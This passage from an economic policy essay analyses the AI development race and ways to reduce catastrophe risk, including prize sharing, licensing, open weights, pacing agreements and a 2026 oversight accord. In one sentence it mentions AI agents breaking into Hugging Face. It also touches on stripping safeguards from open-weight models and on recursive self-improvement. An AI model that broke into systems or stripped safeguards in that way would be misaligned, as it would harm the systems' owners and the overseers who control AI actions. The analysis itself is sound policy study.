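The proposal works only if inventing something a second time costs about as much as the first time. If copying is cheap, competition may drive the price so low that the original inventor cannot recover its costs. Maurer and Scotchmer suggest that companies prove they invented something independently by having engineers work in "clean rooms", without access to the rival's technology. They also warn that if races bring useful inventions sooner, a smaller prize could slow progress.

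Shapiro (2005), in *Prior User Rights*, considers research that may fail and finds that sharing the market can still be worthwhile, even though each firm then invests less. This depends on how much society loses for each dollar that inventors earn. With the demand curve in the example above, a monopoly costs society 50 cents in lost sales for every dollar of profit, while a market with two firms costs 25 cents. Lawmakers could therefore let two inventors share the market and make patents last longer.

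Shapiro also finds that sharing encourages firms to try different research approaches, because making the same discovery as a rival becomes less profitable. This might help in AI, since firms in Choi and colleagues' model are more likely to rush when their products are similar. The main drawback is that inventors may keep more of their work secret if they no longer need a patent to protect themselves.

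Denicolò and Franzoni (2010), in *On the Winner-Take-All Principle in Innovation Races*, reply that sharing the prize may turn a race into a waiting game and encourage wasteful duplication. In the example, once one firm is selling a product, another could spend 30 million reinventing it and earn 44 million. In Franzoni and Denicolò (2011), *Rewarding Innovation Efficiently*, they add that the loser's "consolation prize" reduces the incentive to innovate, because a firm that invests more to win lowers its chance of receiving that prize.

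The objection about duplication has two answers. Vermont (2006), in *Independent Invention as a Defense to Patent Infringement*, would protect only inventors who finished before they had notice that someone else had succeeded. Maurer and Scotchmer expect the first inventor to license its product to other firms, which would leave a latecomer too little profit to justify reinventing it. But such licensing may be uncommon, since Denicolò and Franzoni (2008), in *Innovation, Duplication, and the Contract Theory of Patents*, conclude from the available evidence that companies license trade secrets only to a limited extent.

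The risk of a waiting game depends on the market. *Dynamic competition and intellectual property rights in a model of product development* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2019) finds that firms hold back when demand is growing quickly and unpredictably. Demand for AI seems to fit that description, but developers keep releasing new models even though rivals copy them, so a waiting game doesn't look like an immediate danger.

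Denicolò and Franzoni conclude that winner-take-all is often better, especially in highly innovative industries. They argue from the incentive to innovate and the waste of duplicated research, not from safety. If a product could do great harm to third parties, weakening the incentive to finish first might be worth some duplicated research.

The United States has tried a weak form of sharing. Since 2011, a company that was already using an invention has had a defense against someone who patents it later. Lemley (2024), in *Where Are All the Prior Users in Patent Cases?*, found only four court decisions in thirteen years that considered the defense in substance, and one that applied it. The company must have used the invention for more than a year before the other party filed for the patent. It cannot extend the right to a new factory, and it loses the right if someone buys the company. Many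 other countries have broader rights, and a US government study counted 90 judgments on such rights in Japan alone. These counts don't show whether companies with these rights take longer to test their inventions.

### Licences, cross-licences and pools

A winner can license its invention to the companies it beat, but this sometimes makes winning more attractive. Suppose a licence would let the loser earn 40 million dollars, and the winner charges 35 million for it. The loser keeps 5 million and the winner gains 35 million, so the gap between them grows by 30 million, less any sales the winner loses to its new competitor. To weaken the race, companies have to agree on a low price before they know who will win.

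Cross-licences can do this by letting two companies use each other's patents, including future ones. Intel and AMD had such an agreement in 2000, when they were racing to sell the fastest processor. Neither had to fear that the other's patents would shut it out, but each could still win sales by launching first, and Intel released a faulty chip.

A patent pool combines the patents of several companies and licenses them as a package. The first in the United States, the Sewing Machine Combination, lasted from 1856 to 1877. Ryan Lampe and Petra Moser reported in 2010 that its members patented less while the pool existed, and that sewing machine speeds improved more slowly until it dissolved. The study measured stitches per minute, not reliability, and one nineteenth-century pool may not be typical. Still, the finding suggests that sharing can weaken companies' drive to improve a product as well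 as their drive to be first.

### What protects a lead in AI

Patents matter less in AI than secrecy, computing power and terms of use, so patent reform alone would do little to slow the race. Developers can share their technology in other ways, such as allowing distillation, releasing model weights and publishing research.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google prohibit customers from using their models' outputs to build competing ones. If these bans worked, they would probably increase the pressure to be first, because the leader would keep more of the market and followers would find it harder to catch up. But a leader that rivals couldn't copy might feel secure enough to spend longer on testing. Training on another model's outputs, known as distillation, can also spread that model's abilities without its safeguards. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and the bans are hard to enforce, as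 Anthropic's complaints about fraudulent accounts suggest.

Licences for open-weight models vary. Meta's early Llama licences barred people from using the model's outputs to improve other language models, but Meta relaxed this rule in July 2024. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under a licence that explicitly allows distillation. Permissive licences let companies that have fallen behind build on the leader's work, which makes losing less damaging. But a developer can preserve its lead by releasing an older model and keeping its best one private. Users can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

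Companies that share safety findings give away less of the prize than if they shared the technology itself. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's models. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies, including these two, agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan notes that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

Gan's model suggests that developers would respond to better safety research by speeding up. Suppose sharing made each month of safety research 25 per cent more productive. If developers kept the same research share, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But a month's delay would then remove less danger, so they would raise their research share from 50 to 61 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to 66 per cent, so the faster race would cancel about a quarter of the benefit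 of sharing.

Competitors also have a reason to hide their failures. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, explain that a firm benefits when its rivals waste time on an approach it already knows is a dead end. In AI, that approach might be a training method that makes models behave dangerously. A disclosure rule that covered only successful results would leave this knowledge hidden.

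### Publishing every capability finding

Gan also considers what would happen if every developer immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable. They would then all advance together from the same frontier.

In the ordinary race, a developer accepts another month's delay only if:

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

V is again the drop in cumulative hazard if all N developers take a month longer. The last term is what a single developer loses in the contest by falling a month behind.

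With full publication, no developer can fall behind, so the last term disappears. The cost of waiting also shrinks. If one developer cuts its research by an amount that would have delayed its own progress by a month, the shared frontier slips by only 1/N of a month, because the other developers keep moving it forward. The developer loses r/N from receiving its payoff later, and the danger falls by V/N. It therefore accepts the delay if:

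V/N ≥ r/N, or V ≥ r

This is the same hurdle as under a common limit, so the takeoff period again lengthens to 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6 per cent. The developers slow down without being ordered to, because racing ahead no longer brings any private gain.

The result holds only if developers publish everything immediately. At the contest sensitivity Gan uses, a developer that used a six-month publication delay to get six months ahead of two rivals would raise its chance of winning from 33 to 44 per cent. A one-month lead would raise it only to 35 per cent, so short delays may do little harm.

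Secret research is harder to deal with. A developer could publish its routine findings and keep its best ideas private, and outsiders couldn't easily tell. It would gain more by cheating if its rivals published more, because it could combine their findings with its own secrets. Foreign developers could do the same without breaking any promise. Sharing findings only among domestic companies would require keeping them from foreign competitors, which is difficult if thousands of employees have access.

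Misuse is the most serious objection to open publication. A method that makes a model better at finding software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, and OpenAI and Anthropic withheld their recent discoveries in cryptography for this reason. Gan's model assumes that all the danger comes from a fixed number of developers. In practice, publication would let anyone with enough computing power join them, including people who don't care about the risk.

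Publication could also weaken the incentive to invest. The model assumes that the only downside of research for a developer is its effect on the shared frontier, and that computing power keeps growing regardless of what developers earn. In practice, a company that had to give away its results might let others pay for the research. That would slow progress in capabilities, but the company would also have less money for safety.

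The effect on speed is uncertain too. In the model, three developers who publish advance no faster than one developer working alone with the same research share. Real developers might advance faster because they could stop repeating each other's experiments. They would slow down only if they believed the danger was serious. If they thought V was close to zero, publication would remove the race for the prize but give them no reason to delay.

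| Lever | How it could weaken the pressure to rush | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing the prize | Losing costs less | In Gan's model, sharing half lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49% | Less effort, unless luck has heavy tails |
| Safety standard with several suppliers | Unsafe work earns nothing, and a late supplier can still earn something | Vaccine and spacecraft contracts, without a comparison group | Higher spending and no protection against hidden faults |
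| Windfall clause | Companies compete for a smaller private prize | The model by Bova and colleagues, with no real-world test | Every competitor must join, value its donations and keep its promise |
| Rights for independent inventors | A close second can still sell its product | Theory on both sides, and a US right that companies rarely use | Possible waiting, duplication and secrecy |
| Cross-licences and patent pools | Patents can't shut out a loser | Intel and AMD still raced, and one pool slowed innovation | Less reason to improve products |
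| Open weights and distillation | Followers can catch up cheaply | Rapid copying, but no measured effect on testing | Copies without safeguards and less reason to invest |
| Shared safety findings | Safety work becomes more productive, though the prize stays the same | In Gan's model, a 25% improvement lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 66% | Developers speed up in response |
| Immediate publication of capability findings | Nobody can get ahead | In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe falls to 6% | Misuse, secret research, foreign rivals and weaker investment |

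## One developer's restraint compared with limits on all

Most ways of shrinking the prize need new laws or every competitor's agreement, but a single developer can slow down whenever it likes. How much this achieves depends largely on whether its rivals, who stay free to choose, slow down too.

### Whether rivals follow

In the AGI model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one firm convincingly commits to investing more in safety and moving more cautiously, its competitors should also slow down, according to UChicago News, and every firm can end up better off.

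In Gan's model, whether rivals also slow down when one developer does depends on the size of the prize. When one developer slows, each rival becomes more likely to win. With fewer serious competitors left, a month's lead can shift a rival's odds by more, which makes speed more valuable. But a rival that expects to win also has more to lose in a catastrophe, which makes speed less attractive. If one developer slows slightly, its rivals follow only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times one developer's ordinary business, where N is the number of developers. If it is worth less, they speed up. With two developers, the prize is always large enough for the rival to follow. With three, it must be worth more than three ordinary businesses, and with four, more than eight.

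Gan's main example has three developers and a prize worth exactly three businesses. All three start with 50 per cent of their computing power in research and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Because the prize is exactly that size, a small cut in research by one developer does not change how much the others do. A larger cut slows them only slightly.

| Research share of the cautious developer | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three adopt the cautious share |
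|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In each case, one developer's restraint achieves less than a third of what the same limit would achieve if applied to everyone. Most of that effect comes from the cautious developer no longer adding its own share of the danger. In the last row, the chance of catastrophe would still fall to about 61 per cent if the rivals didn't respond at all.

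Gan's formulas also show why a company would hesitate to limit itself alone. The developer in the last row has only about a 1 per cent chance of winning the prize. Its expected payoff falls by a fifth, even though catastrophe is less likely, while each rival's roughly doubles. If all three adopted the same limit, each would expect more than three times its payoff from racing.

The two models disagree less than they seem to. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors assume that being first is enormously valuable, and in Gan's model rivals also slow down when the prize is large. The bigger difference is that a cautious firm in the first model moves resources from speed to safety, whereas Gan holds safety research fixed, so a developer that slows down just serves more customers.

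There is little real evidence on how rivals respond when one developer holds back. When OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in 2026, Anthropic didn't join it. But both models assume a lasting commitment rather than a short pause.

### Stopping when rivals can see it

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, somebody asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and try to explain why such an agreement is difficult.

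In one model, two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. Only developing new technology is dangerous, so firms that have stopped can safely keep earning from existing technology.

Suppose a year of development raises a firm's profits by 20 per cent, while a year of development by its rival lowers them by 15 per cent. The risk of disaster starts at 5 per cent a year and doubles every year. If the firms could act together, they would stop at once, because when both develop, each firm's profits rise by only 5 per cent a year, which is no more than the risk. As competitors, they continue for two years, until the risk reaches 20 per cent a year. The chance of a disaster during those two years is 19 per cent.

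The two firms stop racing after two years because each can see what the other does. From then on, a firm racing alone would risk more than it gained, so if one stops, the other immediately stops too. Before then, a firm that stopped would fall behind its rival.

This reasoning can fail if a firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped. The firm that stops then falls behind while its rival continues to create danger. Racing until a disaster can then be an equilibrium, although there are still equilibria in which both firms stop. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with an interest rate of 10 per cent a year and a disaster expected in about a year, the news would have to take more than 15 years to arrive for racing to be an equilibrium. Shorter delays are enough if the danger is lower or the firms are less patient.

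Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm in that example thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance that its rival would ever be willing to stop. The outcome then depends on how quickly firms learn of a stop:

| Average delay | What willing firms do |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | Either stop together at once or never stop |
| 7 months to 2.3 years | Never stop |
| Less than 7 months | Can stop again, and are less likely to race forever as the delay shrinks |

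Slightly faster news about whether a rival has stopped makes things worse, because each firm would rather stop second. A firm that will soon find out loses little by racing on until then, but if both firms wait, neither stops. Once the news is fast enough, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will follow almost immediately.

The firms in the example need so little trust because the danger is so high. If each firm thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the other was willing, and news took less than seven months to arrive, two willing firms would race forever less than 1 per cent of the time.

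The results depend on the assumption that stopping is permanent and makes the firms safe. If technology they had already built remained dangerous, they would weigh the gain from continuing against how much the risk would grow, not how large it already was, so a severe but steady risk would give them no reason to stop.

### Keeping pace with safety research

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model firms that can slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed, and disaster is possible only when the leading firm is ahead of safety research. Firms that pace themselves advance together at the same rate as safety research.

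Suppose the profit figures are the same as in the previous example, safety research moves half as fast as the firms can, and getting ahead of that research brings a constant yearly risk of disaster.

- **Below 2.5 per cent a year:** pacing cannot last, because each firm would do better by racing.
- **Between 2.5 and 10 per cent:** pacing and racing are both equilibria.
- **Above 10 per cent:** pacing is an equilibrium, but endless racing is not. Even against a rival that never slows, a firm gains by staying at the safe speed for a while.

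In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If safety research moved at 80 per cent of the firms' top speed, the two thresholds would fall to 1 and 4 per cent.

A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reaches a similar conclusion with simpler arithmetic. If a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, building a dangerous AI while the other side holds back is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below 10 per cent. Above that, each side prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will. An agreement would then need little enforcement, but each side would still need a way to check that the other was holding back.

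Pacing may also come too late. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader keeps racing when technology is already far ahead of safety research, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and still leave the leader exposed to disaster.

Unreleased models also make pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can race in secret until it releases one. In the example, with an interest rate of 10 per cent and a yearly risk of 3 per cent, pacing lasts only if models stay hidden for less than about 11 months. With a yearly risk of 5 per cent, it would last even if they stayed hidden for nearly five years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the time models stay hidden.

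### When information makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, which seems to conflict with the case for openness. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that such information can increase or reduce risk-taking in a race for a dangerous military technology. States have less reason to take risks when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, and more when they learn that they are close. Small leads matter most in decisive races, which are usually more dangerous.

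The disagreement comes partly from what competitors can do with information about their rivals. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once, so learning that a rival is close can only change how much risk it takes. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms can respond to each other over time, so a firm has a reason to slow down if its rival will notice.

This suggests that evaluators should report whether each developer is keeping to an agreed pace, but not exactly how close the developers are to one another. Companies may still be able to work out roughly how close they are from released models.

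### The proposals of 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He argued that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a more capable group might do. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to make their models safer.

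His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law prevents this. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. The first step was the only one Anthropic committed to taking on its own.

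In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that rivals copy good practices. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and he says those companies then nearly always take more interest in those practices. He has an obvious stake in this account, and a rival can copy a popular safety practice far more easily than it can give up a lead.

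On September 29, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. As Gan describes it, the accord asks each company for four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
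- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but nothing about how fast companies develop AI.

Under one American proposal, by the AI Futures Project, outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company and the government would cap it. In November, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, and would regulate the pace of development more generally. OpenAI also wants to pace development, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

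### Audits without a speed limit

Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race. Each developer can still choose how much computing power to put into research, and still gains as much by getting ahead. Even if the four layers became law, companies would still decide how fast to go.

Audits might still lead companies to do more safety work. Gan estimates the effect by raising the share of computing power that every developer spends on safety:

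| Safety share | Research share when racing | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common limit on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

Developers race harder in response, as they do when safety findings are shared. Even when a quarter of all computing power goes to safety, the chance of catastrophe is more than half.

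But a fall from 75 to 54 per cent is substantial, and slightly more than one developer achieves in the same model by almost stopping its research. If audits instead made safety research twice as productive, the chance would fall to 44 per cent, even with developers racing as fast as they could. So Gan's own figures support audits as a way to reduce risk, though not as a replacement for a speed limit. They don't show that this accord would cause such large changes, because the accord sets no minimum for safety spending and Gan doesn't model how well auditors do their job.

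Audits could also make a speed limit more workable. A government cannot enforce a limit on research it cannot see, and Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that companies are more willing to pace themselves when they can detect a rival's secret progress. But the accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, so rivals may learn little from them.

### What a common limit would cost

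A common limit makes cheating more tempting because those who obey it move slowly. By Gan's formulas, if two developers kept to the best common limit while a third secretly put half its computing power into research, the third would finish 51 months ahead and have about a 96 per cent chance of winning. Its expected payoff would rise by about 40 per cent, while the chance of catastrophe would rise from 6 per cent to about 40 per cent. Inspectors would struggle to detect this by counting chips, because developers use the same chips for research and for serving customers.

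A foreign developer outside the agreement could do the same thing legally. If it were as capable as the others and created as much danger, the figures would be identical. A developer that started well behind would gain less, so a country with a long lead could accept some delay. Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls on chips, which he hopes would preserve the American lead. But the controls could also make an agreement harder to reach if China sees them as an attempt to win the race.

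Domestic competition law is an obstacle to shared restraint, since it exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back. US Department of Justice guidance allows some joint research and standard-setting if the benefits outweigh the harm to competition. Gan argues that regulators should treat agreements on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. Companies could use meetings about safety to discuss prices, and slower research could leave customers with worse products. If the government set a limit, companies wouldn't need to negotiate one among themselves.

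Limits on all developers could protect the companies that are already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing down. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

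A company's proposal can be sound even if it serves the company's interests. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that firms may support common rules because the rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. In Gan's model, every developer gains from a common limit, and none improves its position relative to the others. But the model doesn't include newcomers, who would find it harder to catch up if the limit also applied to them. Exempting them would let them catch up, but could let the most dangerous work move to companies with less oversight.

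Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors see some advantage in having fewer competitors, which sharpens the conflict with competition policy. They also see merit in a government-backed developer that puts safety first, because it could encourage private companies to be more cautious. This would add a competitor rather than limit existing companies, but it would work only if the others followed its example.

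The last drawback is delay. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and a slower pace could make other people miss treatments in the same way. Gan's best common limit for the developers would delay the most capable AI by more than four years, although customers would get more use of existing models in the meantime because less computing power would go to research.

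A shorter delay would keep a good part of the benefit. A common limit that added only 12 months would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 per cent. The next 39 months would cut it by another 41 percentage points, so each month of the first year removes, on average, about twice as much risk as each later month. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 per cent, even the full 51-month delay would lower it by only 21 points.
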